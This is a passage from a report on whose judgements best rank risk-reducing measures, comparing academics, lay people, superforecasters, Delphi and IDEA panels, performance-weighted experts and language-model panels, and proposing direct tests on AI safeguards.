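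Overlap is the easiest to measure, at least for safeguards built into AI models. A developer can run the same thousand attacks against safeguard A, safeguard B and both together. If both together stop no more attacks than A does alone, B adds nothing to A against those attacks, which an expert's rating of B by itself would not have revealed.

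## Who can tell which interventions work best: experts, lay people, forecasters or language models

Nobody has yet checked a ranking of AI measures against what the measures achieved. The best evidence on whose judgement to trust comes from experiments in which people predicted how well a set of treatments would work and researchers then measured the effects. Most of these treatments were small attempts to change behaviour, such as text messages about vaccines, so applying the results to a law or a safeguard takes some care.

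In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Each worker got one of 18 treatments, whose instructions differed by about a paragraph. Some treatments offered money for each point scored, while others relied on motives such as helping a charity or keeping up with other workers.

A group of 208 academics saw the results of three treatments and predicted the average score in each of the other 15. PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and 762 online workers also predicted these scores. The average of the academics' forecasts was off by about 5% of the average score, while the typical academic was off by 8%. The averaged forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, and averaging just five academics' forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one.

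### Wrong numbers in the right order

Non-experts predicted the scores less accurately than the academics did. Undergraduates were slightly worse, MBA students clearly worse and online workers much worse. But when DellaVigna and Pope turned each person's predictions into a ranking and compared it with the actual one, the academics' advantage disappeared.

| Measure | Actual cut in risk | Academic's forecast | Online worker's forecast |
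|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 60% |

The academic is off by about five points on average but puts B and C in the wrong order, while the online worker gets the order right despite being off by 50 points every time. In the experiment, non-experts often misjudged the general level of effort, which made their estimates very inaccurate but didn't affect their rankings.

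In each group, a typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the actual ranking. The rankings from group averages reached 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the online workers. With 15 treatments, a correlation of 0.4 means that a treatment typically sits 4.7 places from its true position, compared with 6.1 places in a random order. So one person's ranking is only a modest improvement on shuffling the list. The academics' average brings the typical error down to 2.5 places and the online workers' average to 1.4. (The gap between the two averages deserves less attention, because with so few treatments a handful of swaps would close it.)

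Ranking the measures in the right order is enough for some decisions but not others. A funder who can afford any one of the three measures in the table would correctly choose A using the online worker's numbers. A funder who divides effect by cost could go wrong, because adding the same amount to every estimate favours cheap measures. If A costs twice as much as C, A still cuts the risk 1.5 times as much per dollar as C, but the online worker's numbers make C look 1.5 times as good as A.

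### Credentials and trial questions

Academics with higher rank, more citations, past work on the topic or experience with the online platform did not forecast more accurately. Full professors and highly cited researchers were, if anything, less accurate, although the academics had expected the opposite. Surveys about AI often select respondents by their publications. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, began with researchers who were first authors on important papers. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the options, but there is little reason to think the most eminent of them will rank the options best.

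Accuracy on a trial question was more informative. Non-experts whose forecast for one simple payment treatment was 100 points more accurate were about 30 points more accurate on the other treatments. For academics, the gain was only nine points. DellaVigna and Pope used such signs of ability and effort to select the most promising fifth of the students, who then beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used in the selection. This supports testing respondents before relying on them, although the trial question predicted how well people ranked the treatments less accurately than how well they forecast the size of the effects.

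The online workers came from the same pool as the people who did the task, and everyone knows something about what makes them work harder. Non-experts might therefore also do well at judging whether whistleblower protections would get engineers to speak up. The result is much weaker evidence that they can judge technical safeguards, because few people have experience of what stops a determined attacker from getting dangerous instructions out of a model.

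### Fifty-four programmes at a gym

A large field experiment was less encouraging, as impartial judges failed to predict which of 54 exercise programmes would work best. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested the four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists had designed them in small teams. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%, and the best one offered tiny rewards for returning after a missed workout. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* quotes the finding of "no robust correlations" between predicted and observed effects, and adds that the forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic".

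Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, suspects that the judges were poor at predicting the effects but argues that the study could not show it. The effects ranged only from 0.03 fewer visits a week to 0.40 more. Even with so many members, only 13 of the programmes differed significantly from at least one programme other than the control. Each judge also estimated the effects of only three programmes, so a typical programme had estimates from 17 lay people, nine academics and five practitioners. One programme told members that many Americans exercise and another told them that few do, but no judge saw both.

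Small true differences limit even a perfect judge. Let *T* be the variance of the true effects and *E* the variance that sampling error adds to the measured ones. Someone who knew the true effects exactly would then have an expected correlation with the measured effects of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{T+E}}$$

Collins's figures allow a rough estimate of the best score a judge could have achieved in the gym study. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 visits between two programmes, which implies a sampling error of about 0.07 visits for each programme. If the measured effects follow a bell curve, their range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.095. Removing the sampling error leaves a standard deviation of about 0.064 for the true effects, so a judge who knew the true effects exactly would have had a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the measured ones.

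Noise in the results therefore can't fully explain why the judges showed no skill, and the thin predictions are probably part of the reason. Collins lists two families of similar programmes to show how implausible some predictions were, but in each family the order of the judges' pooled predictions has a correlation of 0.8 with the measured order. This is at most weak evidence of skill, because the families contain only nine programmes between them, most of them statistically indistinguishable.

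A later study of 22 text messages about vaccination fixed much of the problem by having judges predict the result of every message. Collins reports that lay people's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measured vaccination rates. The predictions of the scientists who had designed the messages showed no correlation, and neither group picked the best message.

Some AI measures should be easier to tell apart than gym programmes. A licensing law and an online hub of security guidance, for example, probably differ a great deal in their effects. Measures near the top of a list may have more similar effects. If audits and incident reporting would reduce a risk by almost the same amount, no group of judges will rank them reliably, but ranking them wrongly would do little harm unless one is much more expensive than the other.

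### Too much faith in treatments

Scientists tend to overestimate the effects of the treatments they study. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, re-analysed five studies, including the gym and key-pressing experiments, in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results. The table covers three of these studies.

| Treatments | Average predicted effect | Average measured effect |
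|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes (extra visits a week) | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Vaccination messages (extra vaccinations per 100 people) | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 126 trials by two American "nudge units" (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 |

In all three, predicting that no treatment had any effect would have produced smaller squared errors than the scientists' predictions did. In the key-pressing experiment, economists' predictions were no better than a straight-line interpolation between the three results they had seen.

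These results show that the forecasts of effect size were very poor, but they are little evidence of how well the forecasts ranked the treatments. A forecast of no effect gives every treatment the same score, so it cannot rank them. Squaring the errors also gives a lot of weight to a few very wrong answers, which probably matters for the vaccination messages. For those messages, Bowen's margin of error for the average overestimate runs from 0.3 to 5.9 vaccinations per 100 people, while Collins reports that the scientists *underestimated* the increase by about a quarter.

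The scientists' predictions in the table are too high by factors of about 15, two and three. Because these factors differ so much, an organiser can't correct the predictions by dividing them all by the same number. Nobody knows which factor, if any, applies to predictions about AI measures.

Bowen suggests that people asked about a treatment focus on it and forget everything else that affects the outcome, such as work schedules, moods and the weather. An expert asked about audits could similarly forget how much else determines whether a model causes harm. Overrating a weak measure can also reduce support for a stronger one. Bowen cites an experiment in which policymakers supported a carbon tax less when a nudge was also on offer, but their support rose again once they learned how little the nudge did.

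The broadest evidence on human forecasters comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which collected 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of them with results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others. Those who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, which is a concern for surveys that let experts decide which items they know enough to rate.

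### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial much closer to AI risk, in which 153 novices tried to carry out laboratory work of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. They had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. Five of the 76 people without the models (6.6%) completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 with them (5.2%).

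Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. The table gives their median answers.

| Group | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This order held in more than three-quarters of random resamples of the respondents, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

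The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how often beginners succeed at all. Their medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial found a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Both predictions fall inside that interval, so we cannot tell from the trial which group predicted the ratio better.

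In percentage points, all the medians look too high. The superforecasters' medians imply eight extra successes per 100 novices and the virologists' imply ten, while the trial found 1.4 fewer, give or take about 7.5. A safeguard that blocked this help would have prevented fewer successes than either group expected, so both would probably have overrated it. Newer models may help more, and even the older ones seem to have helped with one task, growing cells. Among people who stayed for the whole trial, 80% of those with language models succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without.

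Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Although most had greatly overestimated how much the models would help, 30 left their forecast of a large human-caused epidemic unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Leaving the forecast unchanged may have been reasonable, because a small trial of beginners provides little evidence about skilled attackers or later models. Most of the respondents also still expected the success rate with language models to rise in future trials.

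This one trial is not enough reason to replace experts with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters are a reasonable choice for judging measures, particularly when somebody explains the technical details to them, but most of their record is in predicting what will happen, not what a measure would change.

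### Language models as judges of ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models and people rank 30 new technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The projects were still collecting money and had launched after the models' training data ended, so neither group could look up the answer. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked the whole list alone on camera.

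| Judge | Rank-order correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the possible money in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The last column compares what each judge's five favourites raised with what the five most successful projects raised. The managers did far better here than on the full ranking. Amounts ranged from $10 to almost $482,000, so a judge who recognised a few big successes could choose a good set despite ranking the rest badly. The same is true of a funder choosing three measures out of 27 if most of the possible benefit comes from two or three of them. Such a funder should care more about who can identify the best measures than about the correlation for the whole list.

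Gemini's lead over the best investor is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), while its lead over the managers is clear. Comparing the best of 20 models with the best of three investors also favors the models, because the highest of 20 scores reflects more luck than the highest of three. However, Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, and the strongest models mostly did well again, though with somewhat lower correlations.

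Combining the rankings hardly helped. The combined ranking of the best model and the best investor reached 0.67, lower than the model alone. Models from the same family often produced nearly identical rankings, so polling several of them adds little, just as polling more readers of the same forum adds little.

Predicting a crowdfunding result is still quite different from predicting the effect of a safeguard. Each project had one observable outcome, and the judges did not have to estimate what would have happened without the project. The models could also learn from many earlier crowdfunding campaigns, but they have very few AI laws to learn from.

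### Direct forecasts and simulated participants

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested how accurately language models forecast the size of treatment effects. The models read economists' pre-registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and forecast results that became public after the models were trained. They could not search the web. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. For weekly gym visits with a standard deviation of two, that would be an error of about a tenth of a visit.

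Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. In three of the studies that Bowen examined, scientists' forecasts were less accurate than predicting no effect. The studies were different, so these results don't compare people and models directly, but they show that a model can beat the no-effect forecast when many professionals did not.

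The models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly calibrated. For five of the six models in the study, the 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results. Most of the experts whom Colson and Cooke tested on questions from their own fields did much worse.

An error of a tenth of a visit would be excellent for deciding whether a gym programme is worth its cost. It might still be too large for ranking the programmes, whose true effects probably differed by less than that, unless the model made nearly the same error for each. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plans were longer. An organiser who wants a model to assess a proposed AI rule should therefore probably give it the draft text and the enforcement plan, not just a line from a survey form.

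Other researchers use language models to simulate each participant in an experiment, then compare the simulated groups. This has worked less well so far. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two trials that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. In Sweden, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Simulations with four models that the researchers had first trained on related trials and surveys gave effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

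Batistoni and colleagues found that training the models on a pilot sample from the same trial made the simulated vaccination rates look right. But the models mostly reproduced the pilot's results, including its random errors, and their estimates of the effects were not significantly more accurate than a forecast of no effect.

A language model can simulate people's answers realistically and still misestimate the effects of interventions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a tournament of climate interventions in 63 countries. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 participants to compare three small language models with simple regressions. The models predicted people's answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on the interventions'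 effects were about twice as large as the regressions'. Giving the models examples from similar people improved the predicted answers but made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases.

The errors were larger for people's actions than for their beliefs or policy support. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action against it was only 0.11, and the interventions that most increased belief were not the ones that most increased action. Among the people simulated by one model, the correlation was much higher, at 0.39. Human judges could make the same mistake by assuming that companies that praise a safety rule will follow it.

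Simulations may still be good enough for sorting ideas. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulations got the direction of the effects right but could misjudge their size. Zhu and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing which treatments to test on people.

Batistoni's and Li's teams ran their simulations with much weaker models than Astra, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method. For now, an organiser has better evidence for asking a strong model directly what a measure would do than for having it role-play a thousand regulators and engineers.

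### Models against professional forecasters

Models have also caught up with good human forecasters on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, which suggests that a team's size does not make up for its weak members.

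The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026, on a benchmark that the institute runs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison all date from a single exercise in 2024, while the models have kept improving. Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, where people and AI systems forecast in the same season.

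This makes language models a serious option for the conditional forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected from people. A model can answer for every measure on a long list, with and without each of the others in force, which would be too many questions for any human panel. But skill at predicting whether a bill will pass does not prove skill at predicting the law's effects. Models and people also learn about AI safety from much of the same writing, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

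### A contest on real safeguards

Organisers could test all four kinds of judge directly on AI measures, starting with technical safeguards. For example, before running the same thousand attacks against each of 20 safeguards, a developer could ask security experts, engineers from other fields, superforecasters and several language models to each predict the share of attacks that every safeguard will stop. The developer would then score how close the predicted shares were to the actual shares, and how closely the predicted ranking of the safeguards matched the actual ranking.

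Such a contest would avoid the main problems of the gym study. With a thousand attacks per safeguard, sampling error would be at most 1.6 percentage points. If the safeguards' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a perfect judge could expect a correlation above 0.99, compared with about 0.7 in the gym study. Every judge would also see the whole list.

The number of safeguards matters more than the number of attacks. If a judge ranks *n* items at random, the correlation with the true order will exceed about 1.64/√(*n* − 1) one time in 20. This threshold is 0.55 for ten safeguards, 0.38 for 20 and 0.31 for 30. A typical individual in the key-pressing experiment had a correlation of about 0.4, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing if there were ten safeguards and only just distinguishable if there were 20.

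The judges who did best would have earned some trust on similar safeguards, but much less on a licensing law, whose effect depends on how companies and regulators behave. Even for safeguards, a fixed set of attacks leaves out what attackers do once they learn how a defence works. The developer should give attackers a few weeks with each safeguard, run the test again and check whether the same judges still do best.

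## Does structure make a group more accurate

Whoever the judges are, an organiser can collect one private answer from each and average them. In the key-pressing experiment, this average was much more accurate than relying on one person. Feedback, discussion and weighting take more time, so a fair test compares their accuracy with that of the plain average.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that almost everybody in a group shares. A structured process might, because one well-informed member could persuade the others to correct it in a second round.

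### Delphi against meetings and averages

Dalkey tested Delphi at RAND in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants estimated figures they did not know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965.

The comparison with meetings used ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered half of 20 questions by discussion and the other half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion's joint answer on seven. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about one time in four. The meetings were also better run than most, because the groups had to list what they knew and try several ways of estimating before settling on an answer.

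Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups did better on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked did better on two. Economic indices tend to move together, so these results are weaker evidence for Delphi than the same results on 16 independent questions would be.

To isolate the effect of feedback, Dalkey compared each group's median before and after its members saw a summary of the first answers. Two other groups answered twice without seeing anything in between.

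| Change in the median from first to second answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 groups with feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Two groups without feedback | 13 | 11 | 16 |

Feedback helped more often than it hurt. Thinking again without feedback did not help, but the second row covers only 40 questions. When the two groups in that row got feedback in a third round, one improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the other improved on six and got worse on six. Dalkey called the improvement from feedback "not particularly impressive".

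Some of the gain that people attribute to feedback may come from a poor choice of average. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people answer 80, 110, 120, 300 and 500. The mean is 222 and the median is 120. If everyone moves halfway to the median in a second round, without learning anything, the mean falls to 171, which cuts its error by 42%. The median stays at 120 because it doesn't depend on how far off the two highest answers are, so an organiser who used it would have gained nothing from the second round.

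Dalkey's 89 improvements can't all be of this kind, because he scored medians, and a median moves only if somebody's answer crosses it. The students seem to have had some useful knowledge that they hadn't used in their first answers. Sharing their reasons as well as their numbers did not improve accuracy further, but students probably had few good reasons to offer about telephones in Africa. Sharing reasons might help more on a panel about AI audits, where one member may have carried out an audit.

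Feedback also brought the answers together faster than it brought them closer to the truth, so the last-round spread makes a group look more certain than it should. The first-round spread is a better guide to accuracy. On the questions where groups rated their own competence highest, the median was typically off by about 15% when the first answers were close together, and by a factor of almost five when they were far apart. An organiser short of time could run a second round only for the measures with the widest first-round spread, but would risk missing measures on which everyone agrees and is wrong.

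Later experiments mostly favour Delphi. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Tie | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining individual answers without feedback | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If each study had been a coin toss, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would come up about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that feedback adds something to a plain average is therefore fairly good, though a count of wins does not show how much. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, and they warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways. Their review weakens Sackman's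 charge that nobody had validated Delphi, but more for simple laboratory tasks than for panels of experts judging a new technology.

### What discussion adds

The IDEA protocol puts a discussion between two private estimates. One of Dalkey's experiments used almost the same order decades earlier. Twenty-three students answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered privately a third time.

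| Change in the median | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From first to last answers | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion changed more medians than feedback did, but it made them worse nearly as often as it made them better. Campbell's groups also ended with a discussion in which they had to agree on a joint forecast. Groups that had already been through Delphi made seven of nine forecasts worse, while groups that had not been through it improved six of nine. Discussion may help most when a group has not yet shared what it knows in some other way.

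Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that people generally agree that structured groups can reduce bias, but still disagree about how best to collect and combine the answers. In Hemming and colleagues' starfish example, the median would have dealt with the outlier without any discussion, so a convincing test of IDEA should report how often discussion improves the median.

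Almanac questions also leave little for a discussion to clarify, because they use familiar terms such as "telephone". Experts ranking AI measures can disagree about what counts as an audit, so these tests probably understate how much discussion would help them.

### Equal or unequal weights

Of the three procedures, performance weighting has the most systematic evidence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke) tested it on 33 professional studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

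The researchers set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the group on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split, of which there are 45 in a study with ten seed questions. The weighted group had a higher average score than the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.6 times as high.

That score is calibration multiplied by information, which is also how the weights are set, so the test measures what the method is designed to maximize. Equal weights did slightly better on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weighting scored higher overall because it gave narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are valuable to someone planning for the worst case, but much less so to someone who only wants to know which measure ranks first.

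For a single best estimate, most of the gain came without performance weights. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting one.

| Method | Typical error, with the first method as 100 |
|---|---|
| Average the experts' medians | 100 |
| Combine their full distributions with equal weights, then take the median | 68 |
| Combine their full distributions with performance weights, then take the median | 61 |

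Equal weights achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The true share may be higher. Unlike the 42 wins, these figures do not come from held-back questions, so they probably overstate how well the performance weights work.

In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200. The comparison did not include the median of the experts' medians, a simpler way to limit the effect of high answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires full distributions.

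Critics of performance weighting doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify giving experts unequal weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies to two of these critics, Bolger and Rowe, and objects that their evaluation did not use the public data on how experts had performed.

Cooke and colleagues later used such data to test whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts are better than others at the seed questions. The shuffling can't show whether the same people would be better at judging an untried AI law, so the critics' doubt still applies there.

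The weights can also be unstable. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of them received no weight under some choices and all of it under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

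For a ranking of measures, equal weights look like the better default. Cooke and colleagues say the main obstacles to performance weighting are the time that testing takes and the shortage of qualified analysts. Using equal weights avoids both and keeps most of the accuracy. The exception is a decision that depends on the width of the estimated range, such as one about how badly a DNA screening rule might fail.

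### Panels of language models

If language models could fill the panel, structured elicitation would take very little time or money. Lorenz and Fritz built a system in which one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert gives an estimate with reasons, a mediator (also a language model) summarises the answers without names, and the experts then revise their estimates. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz's versions of three human studies took 5 to 24 minutes per run and cost $2 to $76.

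In the test with known answers, panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. They were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average success rate would have been off by 12 to 20. The estimates drew on knowledge about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions, the correlation with the true rates was weak for one set of tasks and negative for the other two. Memory does not explain the panels' accuracy, since the models did much worse when they had to recall one benchmark's scores without seeing the other agents' results.

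But the panels in this test answered only once, so the test shows that language models can estimate such rates but doesn't show that rounds of feedback improve their estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports early experiments in which a second round for simulated experts did not significantly change the quality of the estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz did use two rounds when they repeated the human studies, but those studies concern quantities that nobody can check, so the models' estimates can only be compared with people's. In one study, two human panels estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to develop working malware. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5 points on average, but the two panels differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6. In a study of melting ice sheets,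 both models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human estimate of 120 mm.

In the third study, the ransomware part of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts followed the IDEA protocol. The table gives the second-round medians for attackers with the most capable AI the panels considered.

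| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The original study had compared human experts with five personas of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The personas' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. Some personas also gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

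On the same scenario, one Claude model gave answers well below those of the human experts, and another gave answers far above them. The prompts also differed, but an organiser can't correct such panels by multiplying every answer by a fixed number.

Misestimating the number of attackers matters when a list includes measures against different kinds of attack. Overestimating the number of ransomware groups, for example, would rank every measure against ransomware too high. The error need not change the order of measures against the same kind of attack.

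### Why copies of one model share mistakes

Five copies of a model have the same training and differ only in the expert persona each is given. In the ransomware study, first answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between the two models when they played the same persona. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4.

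One question in that study shows how feedback can spread a shared mistake. The briefing sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The organisers wanted an estimate of the payment when a victim does pay, and the human experts gave one. But in each model's panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000.

Only one Claude persona read the question as intended, and its first estimate was $575,000. After the mediator's summary mentioned one notably higher estimate, the persona lowered its answer to $275,000, saying its first figure was an outlier. The only GPT persona that read the question as intended kept its answer and explained that the others might be mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question, and all ten personas gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000.

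The model of shared errors from the case for open polls applies here. If the errors of five copies of a model correlate at 0.8, the copies are worth only 1.2 independent estimates, and a thousand copies would be worth 1.25. Five different models whose errors correlate at 0.5 would be worth 1.7. These correlations are only illustrations. Models from different companies are clearly not independent either, since most of the GPT and Claude personas misread the same sentence in the same way. Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but copies of the same model will still tend to share them.

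This suggests a modest use for simulated panels that does not depend on their accuracy. Before sending a questionnaire to people, an organiser could run it through several models and read the reasons they give, looking for signs that a question has two meanings. This would cost a few dollars and could save a round with human experts.

### A direct test

Almost all of this evidence concerns estimates of single quantities, on subjects such as telephones, beef samples and success rates. None of it shows which procedure ranks safeguards correctly. A group can estimate each effect badly and still rank the measures well, as DellaVigna and Pope's online workers did, so the results for quantities may not apply to rankings.

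A direct test would need about 30 measures that researchers can try out within a year. Examples are filters on a chatbot's answers, identity checks that undercover buyers try to get past, and staff training against fraudulent emails. The outcome for each would be the share of attempts it stops. Before the trials begin, three kinds of group would estimate that share for every measure, and the organisers would rank the measures by each group's median:

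- readers of two web forums, in an open poll with visible votes
- 120 experts who answer a private survey once
- 120 experts in ten panels of 12, who follow the IDEA protocol

The organisers should assign the 240 experts to the survey or the panels at random. Otherwise, the panels might do better only because they had better experts. Forum users choose to take part, so they can't be randomly assigned. The poll would therefore show how well a forum does in practice, but not how much of the result is due to the format and how much to the forum's readers.

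Researchers should also sort the survey respondents into ten random groups of 12, so that each procedure produces ten rankings to compare with the trial results. If the rankings' correlations with the true order have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each procedure, the difference between the two average correlations has a standard error of about 0.045. The study would then usually detect an advantage of 0.13 for the panels, but often miss one of 0.05.

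The panels' first answers would serve as a second control. Their median already includes the gain from averaging, so any further gain in the final median would come from feedback and discussion. If the experts also gave quantiles, the organisers could weight them by their performance on 15 of the measures and test those weights on the other 15. They could also add panels of language models at little extra cost, some made up of five copies of one model and others of five different models.

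A correlation alone can't show whether the panels are worth the time they take, so the organisers should also compare how many attempts each group's top three measures stop and how many hours each group spends. Twelve people on a two-day panel use about as much time as a thousand people who each spend 11 minutes on a survey. If the respondents' errors correlate at 0.3, increasing a survey from 12 respondents to a thousand cuts the typical error of the average by only about 8%, so a panel that reduces the error by more than that is a better use of the time. If the errors were independent, the larger survey would cut the typical error to about a ninth, which no panel is likely to match.

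Nobody can test a licensing law in the same way. The nearest substitute is a rule that some US states adopt years before others, such as mandatory incident reporting. Groups could predict its effects, though the states that adopt it first may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the number of incidents.
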